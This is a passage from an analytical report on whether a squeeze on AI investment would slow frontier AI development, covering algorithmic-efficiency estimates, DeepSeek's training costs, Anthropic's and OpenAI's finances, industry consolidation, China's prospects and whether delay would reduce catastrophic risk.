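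Because the scale was fixed, 1.57-fold is a rough guide to what a developer might gain without scaling up. In the flat-budget example, it gives effective compute growth of 2.2-fold a year, or 31 per cent of the former pace. This estimate could easily be too low, since Patel and Han left out synthetic data and everything developers do after initial training. It could also be too high for the frontier, because they suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, as large models can also learn from mediocre text.

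### What drove the best models

Models that companies have released provide another test of the condition. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) collected scores for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It used a regression to divide the differences in score among training compute, release date, developer, and an unexplained remainder. The release date captures methods shared across the field, and the developer captures proprietary ones.

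Shared algorithmic progress made models 7.5 times more efficient over the period, or about 3.5-fold a year. Over the same period, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That growth was enough to explain the entire improvement in the top score.

The 5,000-fold figure relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, which looks too high. Epoch AI's most generous assumptions for that model were 100,000 chips running for 165 days. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a rate that real training runs don't sustain, this comes to 1.4 × 10²⁷. Compute would then have grown about 1,800-fold, still far more than 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are uncertain, and they found that scale remained the main driver when they excluded those estimates.

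Training efficiency matters more below the frontier. The computation needed to score 15 per cent on the test, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when the comparison included small ones. Shared and proprietary methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. Such reductions make existing capabilities cheaper for everyone, including people who would misuse them. Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow significantly if compute growth does, since more of that progress would have to come from better algorithms.

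Their data can't show how developers would have behaved if compute had been scarce. A company that can multiply its computing power a thousandfold has less reason to make its largest model efficient, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten they had, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale, but scale was still the largest factor.

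### The cost of new ideas

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) comes closest to supporting the hope that cheap research could continue on a flat budget. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and estimated how much computation each one took to develop. The inventors of the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one modern chip at full speed could repeat in about 11 hours. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

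Barnett then asked which of these innovations a strict legal cap would have allowed. Limiting computation to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have allowed about half of them, as would limiting a laboratory to eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

No plausible investor revolt would be nearly as strict. If Barnett's trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations. That would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, with chips running at 40 per cent of full speed. The hypothetical developer whose experimental budget fell from $3.5 billion to $2.1 billion could still pay for about 1,500 such projects a year.

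Developing an innovation takes more resources than Barnett estimated, because he counted only the experiments that researchers reported in the paper introducing it. He left out failed attempts and the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues also worry about the opposite mistake, in which a developer short of chips discards a method that looks useless in a small test but would help at large scale.

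Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the requirement also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If a flat budget buys only 1.4 times as much computation each year, the number of such projects a developer can afford falls by about 45 per cent annually. The 1,500 projects would fall to about 460 after two years and 140 after four. This probably overstates the loss, because researchers would choose projects more carefully as chips got scarcer.

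Coming up with ideas is therefore cheap enough to continue through a few years of tight money, but confirming and exploiting them at scale is expensive. So 57 per cent of the former pace looks too optimistic for a long freeze, and 23 per cent looks too pessimistic for a short one.

### Why estimates of efficiency differ

The flat-budget example assumes that efficiency triples every year, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The estimates vary mostly because researchers measured different things.

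The threefold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who used models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Scher's figures of 16-fold and 60-fold cover 2023 to 2025, include later stages of training, and measure the progress of followers catching up with the leader. Followers can distil a leader's model and already know that the goal is achievable, so they may well progress faster than the frontier does.

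Scher grouped models by capability, identified those that set a new record for low training compute, and drew a line through the records in each group. The implied yearly gain in compute efficiency was twofold in one group and nearly 30,000-fold in another, whose records spanned less than seven months. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was about 60-fold.

A reader objected that two of the models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had used huge amounts of computation to make up for weak algorithms, which made them easy to catch up with. Without those two, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher expects a rate of 20-fold overall, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and 200-fold.

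Statistical models avoid some of this noise by making stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result badly in either direction, and Ho called the criticism potentially devastating. Benchmarks are a problem for every method because developers can train models specifically to score well on them.

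*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* collects three estimates close to threefold or fourfold, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Ho's best guess has since risen to about tenfold, counting all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. Ho adds that this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Pace with a flat budget |
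|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 57% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Informal guess | 4× | 61% |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All stages of training | 10× | 71% |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 74% |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | about 60× | 80% |

The last column repeats the flat-budget calculation with each rate, keeping the other assumptions the same. The highest rate is 20 times the lowest, yet the flat-budget pace rises only from 57 to 80 per cent. Whether the rate would hold under a flat budget matters more than which rate is correct.

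### DeepSeek's training cost and what followed

In January 2025 many investors briefly believed that cheaper training would replace larger budgets. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released V3 the month before, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments.

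DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the price of the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a model based on the H100. Buyers were paying about $28,000 for an H100, and at that price the chips would have cost about $57 million. Comparing the $5.6 million with a US developer's annual budget meant comparing one final training run with a whole research programme.

The saving was still impressive compared with other training runs. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, note that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips and performed no better. DeepSeek had combined a sparse design with lower-precision arithmetic and a more memory-efficient way of keeping track of earlier text. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3 and estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours,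 close to what DeepSeek reported. The cost was believable and consistent with the known relationship between computation and performance.

Investors reacted as though cheaper training could replace larger budgets. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 per cent, wiping out $589 billion of market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Nusca (2025) called it the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10 per cent.

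Spending on AI chips rose after the scare. Epoch AI estimates that it went from $38.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $42 billion in the next quarter and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, all in 2025 dollars. Orders placed before the scare probably account for much of the spending in early 2025, but they are unlikely to explain a 56 per cent rise over the whole year. The chips bought in 2025 also delivered 91 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, so computing power grew much faster than spending.

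The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. This requires demand to respond strongly. If the price of using AI falls by two-thirds, customers must use more than three times as much before their total spending rises. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $105 billion by August 2026, so demand was clearly strong.

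But it isn't clear that lower costs created the demand. You and Bye suggest that revenue took off in 2026 because AI coding agents had become really useful. Prices also support this view. In April 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model, while Anthropic charged $25 and OpenAI $30, according to Fortune (2026). Many customers paid seven or eight times as much for a better model. The DeepSeek episode is good evidence that cheaper training doesn't reduce spending when demand is growing, but weaker evidence that cheaper training causes that growth.

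DeepSeek's later history is better evidence on whether thrift can replace chips. In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the best models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In July 2026 he told investors, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to minutes seen by the news service Yicai (Zhang, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). DeepSeek was by then on its second fundraising round, which it suspended days after the remarks spread online, as Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

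DeepSeek trails the leading developers by only three to six months despite having much less computing power, which is the best evidence that scarcity need not be crippling. But DeepSeek can study its competitors' models. If tighter budgets slowed the leaders too, DeepSeek would have less to learn from them.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems may soon take over from human researchers the search for cheaper ways to train models. If they can do this research, a developer might make up for the missing chips with more and faster work on algorithms. In the flat-budget example, keeping effective compute growing 12.6-fold a year would require algorithmic efficiency to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. On a logarithmic scale, that means doubling the speed of algorithmic progress and sustaining it. If progress depends fully on experiments, the starting rate is only 1.3-fold a year,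 and progress would have to speed up more than eightfold on the same scale.

There is good evidence that AI already does a meaningful share of the work of AI development, but only weak evidence that it can do so in place of chips. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled, but Anthropic was adding chips quickly at the same time, and METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of the acceleration came from AI assistance.

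AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. By Epoch AI's figures for agentic inference, a given amount of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work this year as last. With hardware also 1.4 times cheaper, a developer that kept its budget for AI researchers flat could run about 2.5 times as much AI labour each year as the year before. That is well short of the nearly sevenfold growth needed to offset a halving of compute growth in Whitfill and colleagues' model. More capable models would narrow the gap because they would waste fewer experiments.

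Ho also considered the software-only singularity that Whitfill and colleagues' main model rules out. One could occur if doubling the total research effort to date would more than double algorithmic efficiency, because each improvement would then help to produce a larger one. The process would gradually stop if efficiency less than doubled. Published estimates of the gain fall on both sides of a doubling.

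Ho thinks many of those estimates are based on too slow a rate of past progress, and that correcting this would make an acceleration more likely. But some gains that came from training larger models are also attributed to researchers in those estimates, which makes an acceleration less likely once it is accounted for. Overall, Ho now considers such an acceleration less likely than before, but still sees about a 15 per cent chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year.

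Choosing better training data may be the easiest way for AI researchers to save computation. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many past improvements came from testing which selection of text produced the best model. Automated researchers could run many such tests on small models, although the text that works best for them might not work best for a large model. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for new data would slow AI-driven progress but not stop it from accelerating.

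Whether cheaper training can replace larger budgets has not been properly tested at the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI have added AI researchers and chips at the same time, and neither has yet had to find out how much the researchers could do on a fixed budget.

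## Which developers could still afford frontier AI

A drop in AI funding would slow frontier AI only if it affected every frontier developer, and some depend on outside money far more than others. If investors stopped paying for more chips, Anthropic and OpenAI would both feel the effects, but OpenAI would probably feel them much sooner. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about $118 billion by selling shares, while OpenAI was struggling to sell $20 billion worth.

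| Group, from least to most dependent | Example | Free cash flow | Recent outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable technology groups | Microsoft | positive in Q3 2026 | $25bn of bonds |
| | Alphabet | −$9.1bn in Q3 2026 | $84.75bn of shares |
| | Meta | negative in Q3 2026 | up to $95bn of shares planned |
| | SpaceX, owner of xAI | negative in Q3 2026 | $40bn of debt |
| Independent laboratory with fast-growing revenue | Anthropic | about +$3.45bn in the first half of 2026 | about $118bn of shares |
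| Laboratory still burning cash | OpenAI | about −$45bn expected in 2026 | seeking $20bn |
| Neoclouds | CoreWeave | varies | mostly loans |

Anthropic looks out of place below Alphabet because it rents nearly all its computing power. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic's capital spending over six months was only $482 million. Alphabet spent that much in less than a day in the third quarter. When Anthropic rents a data centre, the cost of building it reduces the landlord's free cash flow, so comparing the two companies by free cash flow makes Anthropic look much more self-sufficient than it is.

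It is more useful to ask what each developer could keep paying for if nobody would lend to it or buy its shares.

### The technology groups

Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, Alphabet could cover the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI expects OpenAI to spend on computing in all of 2026 in about 15 weeks. Alphabet could stop expanding its cloud business and still run a laboratory as expensive as OpenAI, although long-term contracts would keep it from stopping quickly.

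Microsoft is in an even stronger position. It has positive free cash flow and borrows partly because it can do so cheaply. Its $25 billion bond sale equals about 15 per cent of this year's capital budget.

Meta depends more on investors. Its planned $95 billion share sale is about two-thirds of the most it expects to spend on capital projects this year. Almazora (2026), in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, calls it the largest equity raise in the company's history. The sale began with about $35 billion: $22.5 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of securities tied to preferred stock that must later convert into ordinary shares, according to TechSpot's *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending* (2026). Most of the remaining $60 billion (approximately) will come from a new class of non-voting shares, as Hoffman (2026) reports in *Meta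 announces $95B offering to fund AI*, so Meta can raise the money without Mark Zuckerberg giving up control. If nobody bought the shares, Meta would have to build less, but its advertising business could still pay for a very large AI programme.

SpaceX owes $40 billion, nearly half of what it may spend on capital projects in 2026. According to InterCapital, an investment research site, Anthropic has committed to pay SpaceX up to $45 billion through May 2029 to use its Colossus data centres. SpaceX's lenders are therefore relying partly on Anthropic's ability to make those payments.

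### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Nearly all of it came from accounting charges on convertible notes and other financial instruments, mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). The operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion in revenue in the same period of 2025.

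The amount Anthropic earned for each dollar it spent on infrastructure also rose, from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to just over $2 in the second quarter of 2026. Its operations produced $3.93 billion of cash in the half-year, although Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. One good half-year is weak evidence that Anthropic could do without investors.

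Anthropic has plenty of investors' money for now. It received about $91.6 billion from its public share sale in November and another $26 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). Tully had reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, but Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion. Investors therefore demanded a lower price but still supplied a very large sum. At a valuation of $1.8 trillion, Anthropic could have raised the same amount by selling about 17 per cent fewer shares.

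Anthropic's proceeds and the $122 billion of cash and short-term investments that Tully found in the filing total about $240 billion. That would pay for six years of computing at the third quarter's rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter, even with no revenue. But if compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, the money would last only about 18 months.

Anthropic has also promised to spend more than it holds. Tully counts $630 billion across seven computing contracts, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of that, or $441 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives a lower total and Mowshowitz a higher one, roughly $800 billion, partly because each covers a different set of deals. One equipment lease alone costs $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year, which is more than the $17.9 billion a year that Anthropic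 was spending on all computing and infrastructure in the first half.

Anthropic's customers have not made matching commitments. Usage-based sales made up 80 per cent of its first-half revenue, and many customers can use less. Anthropic warns that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements.

In a short slump, computing contracts that Anthropic can't cancel might protect its research. If customers used 30 per cent less of its computing, Anthropic would still have to pay for the idle chips, and its researchers could use many of them. In a long slump, Anthropic would run down its reserves paying for capacity that earned nothing, and it might eventually lose the chips as well. Public shareholders could do little to force an earlier cut, because the founders have 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and a separate trust can choose most of the board, according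 to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### OpenAI's need for investors

Of the leading independent developers, OpenAI is the one that tighter funding could hurt first. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 on revenue of about $35 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). To eliminate the cash burn just by buying less computing, it would need to cut roughly 90 per cent of the $50 billion that Epoch AI expects it to spend on computing. The cut would include chips that serve paying customers, so revenue would fall and OpenAI would start burning cash again.

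OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027 and cash burn to fall only to $40 billion. There is good reason to be cautious about these forecasts, because this year's burn is about 80 per cent more than the company had predicted. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Still, revenue grew by around 50 per cent between the second and third quarters. The third-quarter operating loss was $10.9 billion on the measure given to investors, or about $13.5 billion including pay in shares.

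Investors have become harder to persuade. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and extended the deadline, according to a Financial Times report cited in 金融界's *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模* (2026). An adviser to wealthy individuals said none of their clients wanted to invest, which had never happened before with an AI laboratory. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion by early December.

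Much of this looks like an argument about price. Anthropic was trading at a $1.4 trillion valuation, and one investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." OpenAI could sell its shares for less. Raising $20 billion at half the target valuation would dilute existing owners by about 3 per cent instead of 1.6 per cent, which would be embarrassing but wouldn't stop research.

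OpenAI will need far more than $20 billion, however. In July it projected negative free cash flow totalling $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. The current round would cover about 7 per cent of that, or six months of the cash burn it expects in 2027. If OpenAI had to raise the whole $278 billion at half its target valuation, new investors would own almost a third of the company. Borrowing could reduce the dilution, but OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its debt expensive.

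A public listing would have given OpenAI another source of money. In June, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was considering waiting until 2027 because technology shares were volatile. In September, Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and cited AI safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Altman may well have meant what he said about safety, but the financial reason was reported first, so the delay is weak evidence that safety concerns changed OpenAI's plans.

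SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, had argued that Anthropic should go public before OpenAI, which would put pressure on OpenAI to publish its finances and raise money for its own expansion. Anthropic did go public first. If OpenAI's troubles continue, the redirection view implies that some of its customers, staff, investors and chips would move to Anthropic.

### What lenders charged for Anthropic's computing

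The nearly $50 billion of debt that Epoch AI traced in August is the best available evidence on whether lenders would keep financing frontier computing. The interest rates on that debt show how much lenders trusted Anthropic and how much they trusted its suppliers.

Most of the money goes through AI XPV Platform, a company that borrows to buy Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom then covers most lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion.

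| Loan | Amount | Broadcom covers losses | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior loan A1 | $6bn | yes | 1 percentage point above US government bonds |
| Senior loan A2 | $24bn | yes | 5.75% |
| Junior loan B | $4.5bn | no | 8.5% |

The difference between 5.75 and 8.5 per cent interest on $24 billion is $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this difference as the most Broadcom's support could be worth, because A2's lenders also get repaid before B's. Anthropic spends that much on computing in less than a week at its third-quarter rate, so a higher interest rate alone would not have stopped it. But the loans don't show whether anyone would have lent the other $30 billion without Broadcom's promise.

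The remaining $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents them and provides the capacity to Anthropic, while Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders to one of the sites, Lake Mariner, still charge 7.75 per cent interest. Epoch AI suspects they worry about construction delays and limits on Google's promise.

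These figures support Epoch AI's view that money is not the immediate limit, but they are less reassuring about a general slump. A collapse in demand for AI is the event most likely to make Anthropic stop paying. It would also weaken Broadcom and Google, the companies that promised to cover Anthropic's debts, because both profit from selling AI chips. Google's parent had negative free cash flow even in a boom.

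Suppliers are now planning similar support on a much larger scale. Broadcom and its financial partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for frontier laboratories, including OpenAI, through 2028. The Information cites Nvidia chief Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the full programme could cost $1 trillion, about 20 times the debt Epoch AI traced. Ruppel (2026), in *Digital Power Digest*, reports that Nvidia is also helping to arrange guarantees for as much as $500 billion of computing investment. A guarantee that worked for $30 billion may be harder to repeat at this scale.

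A shortage of credit would affect neoclouds first. Their borrowing costs had risen sharply by the autumn, even though CoreWeave's backlog of signed orders had passed $100 billion in August. A neocloud that borrows $10 billion at 8.5 per cent instead of 5.75 per cent owes another $275 million a year in interest. It can try to pass this on to customers, but not under contracts that already fix the price.

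If a neocloud failed, its creditors would take over its chips and try to rent them out, perhaps at a lower price. Frontier developers would have less computing capacity later, because the neocloud would not build the data centres it otherwise would have.

### How five laboratories could become two

Suppose five laboratories spend $10 billion each on computing. Investors stop funding the weaker ones, and after several mergers two laboratories remain, spending $20 billion each. Total spending falls from $50 billion to $40 billion, but the largest possible training run doubles in size.

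Mergers increase the surviving laboratories' compute only once. At fourfold annual growth, compute doubles every six months, so the mergers put the survivors six months ahead of the trend. If limited funding then holds them to twofold annual growth, they lose that lead within a year. The figures below measure each laboratory's compute at constant prices.

| | At the merger | One year later | Two years later |
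|---|---|---|---|
| One of five laboratories, growing fourfold a year | $10bn | $40bn | $160bn |
| One of two survivors, growing twofold a year | $20bn | $40bn | $80bn |

The largest training run will not grow if the two surviving developers also cut their spending. If each kept spending $10 billion, total spending would fall by 60 per cent and neither could afford a larger run than before. The mergers would allow a larger run while reducing the industry's total spending only if each survivor spent more than $10 billion but less than $25 billion.

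The survivors would also need some of the computing to serve the customers they inherited. Suppose each of the five developers had used $4 billion for inference and $6 billion for research and training. Two survivors serving everyone's customers would need $10 billion each for inference, leaving $10 billion each for research and training. Each survivor's computing for research and training would rise by 67 per cent instead of doubling, and the industry's total for those uses would fall by a third.

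Some chips can't easily be combined for one large training run. The chips in a run exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections, and two half-sized data centres in different states can't necessarily replace one full-sized data centre. Software written for Nvidia's chips also needs work before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's. Existing contracts may reserve the chips for another customer for years. A surviving developer that already uses several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, would have an easier time.

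Even chips that reach a stronger developer may not go toward training. Parekh reports in *AI* that Anthropic was short of computing power when it rented SpaceX's spare capacity, and that Anthropic said the deal would raise usage limits for some of its coding customers. The announced benefit was therefore more inference, though the deal may still have freed other chips for research.

### Mergers, purchases and exits since 2024

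Most of the developers that stopped competing at the frontier because of cost were second-tier. The table includes two deals for suppliers or product companies because people often count them as consolidation among frontier developers.

| Date | Event | Effect on model development | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft hires most of Inflection's staff | Inflection's frontier programme ends | cost |
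| June 2024 | Amazon hires Adept's founders | Adept stops building its own general models | cost |
| August 2024 | Google hires Character.AI's founders | Character.AI relies more on others' models | talent and cost |
| January 2025 | 01.AI moves much of its training team to Alibaba | 01.AI stops pursuing the largest models | cost |
| March 2025 | xAI buys the social network X | xAI continues | strategy |
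| June 2025 | Meta buys 49% of Scale AI, a data supplier | no frontier programme closes | talent |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | xAI continues | strategy and cost |
| 2026 | SpaceX makes a $60bn deal with Cursor, an AI coding company | no frontier programme closes | strategy |

The cost of staying near the frontier factored into decisions at both Adept and 01.AI. Adept, an American start-up that had raised more than $400 million, said its original plan would have required devoting a lot of attention to raising money for its models. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, concluded that training the very largest models was for big companies.

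Character.AI is harder to classify. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, and a major attraction was Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, who had left Google in 2021. But Character.AI also had a financial reason to make a deal, because training its own models was a heavy expense.

xAI's purchase by SpaceX has two plausible motives as well. Elon Musk controlled both companies and promoted the merger as a way to put data centres in orbit. It also gave xAI a richer parent at a time when it was spending far more than it earned. These labels are judgements, since companies rarely announce that they are selling because they can't afford to carry on.

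OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the five developers Epoch AI tracks most closely, all still train large models. Former OpenAI leaders also founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and each company raised billions of dollars before it had much to sell. The record so far fits a field in which the number of developers behind the leaders is shrinking, while a merger that would double the largest training run remains hypothetical.

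### Whether the lead would move abroad

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a crash could help China in the long run. American developers would lay off staff, raise prices and turn to military contracts. Chinese developers draw on state investment, subsidies and private capital, and they have focused on cheaper models that anyone can download and adapt. They could take over markets where American models had become too expensive, especially in poorer countries. Customers who built Chinese models into their infrastructure would find it expensive to switch.

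Chatham House's argument is mostly about who sells AI to the world. A developer can win customers in dozens of countries with a model that is a year behind the best, so China could gain a great deal of influence without leading in frontier capability. Chatham House also relied on the claim that language models had reached a performance plateau, which progress in 2026 has made outdated. Its argument about price holds up better, because DeepSeek's output still costs a fraction of Anthropic's.

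Military contracts are currently too small to replace private investors. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI were worth up to $200 million each, less than half of one per cent of the cash OpenAI expects to burn this year. The US government could pay much more if it decided that a failing laboratory mattered to national security. The crash would then change who funded the laboratory, but it might not change who was ahead in AI.

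Chinese developers can raise money. Z.ai sold shares in January and raised another $5 billion in September. That is about 4 per cent of what Anthropic raised in November, but 27 times what Z.ai spent on research and development compute in the first half of 2025. For a company of Z.ai's size, money is probably no longer the main obstacle.

Chinese developers are still constrained by the supply of chips. DeepSeek plans a major order of Huawei chips for a new data centre, but component shortages could limit how many Huawei can make, according to The Information. If Huawei's factories are already at their limit, doubling every Chinese developer's budget would mostly raise the price of the same chips. An American slump might ease the shortage of any components that both countries' manufacturers use. It would also reduce Nvidia's orders at home, giving the company a strong reason to lobby for more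 exports. Donald Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Chatham House warned, however, that the policy could change quickly and that a crash might lead Washington to tighten controls instead.

Dan Ives's point that slower leaders let others catch up applies to foreign developers as much as to Meta. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind the American leaders, and they slow to half their former pace. If the Chinese developer keeps advancing at the leaders' former pace, it catches up after 12 months.

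Overtaking American developers would probably take Chinese developers longer than catching up with them. Chinese developers move quickly partly because they learn from American models, and they have less left to learn as the gap narrows. Once level, they would have to pay for their own failed experiments, and they would have fewer chips to run them on. Slower American progress could therefore shrink the lead quite quickly without putting China ahead.

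State money from elsewhere is more likely to end up in American laboratories. 金融界 reports that people familiar with OpenAI's funding round expect MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment group, to take part along with other investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Information reports that G42, the UAE's main AI company, has considered American ownership to protect its access to chips. Abu Dhabi could afford its own frontier laboratory, but it would still need the US government's permission to buy the best chips.

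## Whether a financially driven slowdown would reduce risk

If a funding shortage did delay frontier AI by a year, safety researchers, legislators and network defenders would have another year to prepare for more capable systems, and fewer developers might be racing to build them. Both changes could reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by misuse or by an AI system escaping its developers' control. Neither would help much if companies responded to the shortage by cutting safety work.

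### What extra time is worth

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option to buy time to deal with emerging risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that preceded September's sell-off of chip shares, Amodei (2026) also wanted risk prevention to have time to keep up, and warned that developers would have to use the extra time wisely.

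A less intense race might also reduce risk directly. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing diverts time and resources from safety research and encourages secrecy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe racing as a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. But a shortage of money doesn't necessarily end a race, because two companies with half as many chips can still go as fast as they can afford.

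The economist Li Gan has built a model that shows when delay helps. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months. At any moment during it:

danger = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, k is the danger of training a more capable one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the danger at every later stage by 0.36. But a slower developer spends more months exposed to h. If safety knowledge stopped growing, delay would only add exposure, and nobody in the model would want to slow down.

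Cuts to safety work can therefore cancel the benefit of a delay. In Gan's baseline, half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. A developer that spent no compute on safety would learn at half the normal rate. With a year's delay, it would have about 1.3 units of safety knowledge at the end of the period, compared with 1.55 if it had kept its safety work and not delayed. The delay would have to last 18 months to make up for the lost knowledge. If the developer instead halved the share, learning would slow by about 15 per cent, and a delay of just over three months would make up for it.

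These figures are useful for comparing cases, but they aren't forecasts. Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Surveys of AI researchers, by contrast, give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan also assumes that safety learning doesn't depend on a developer's total compute, so the model omits the effect of safety researchers losing chips along with everyone else.

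### Fewer teams in the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the idea that fewer competitors would be safer. In its model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

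A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

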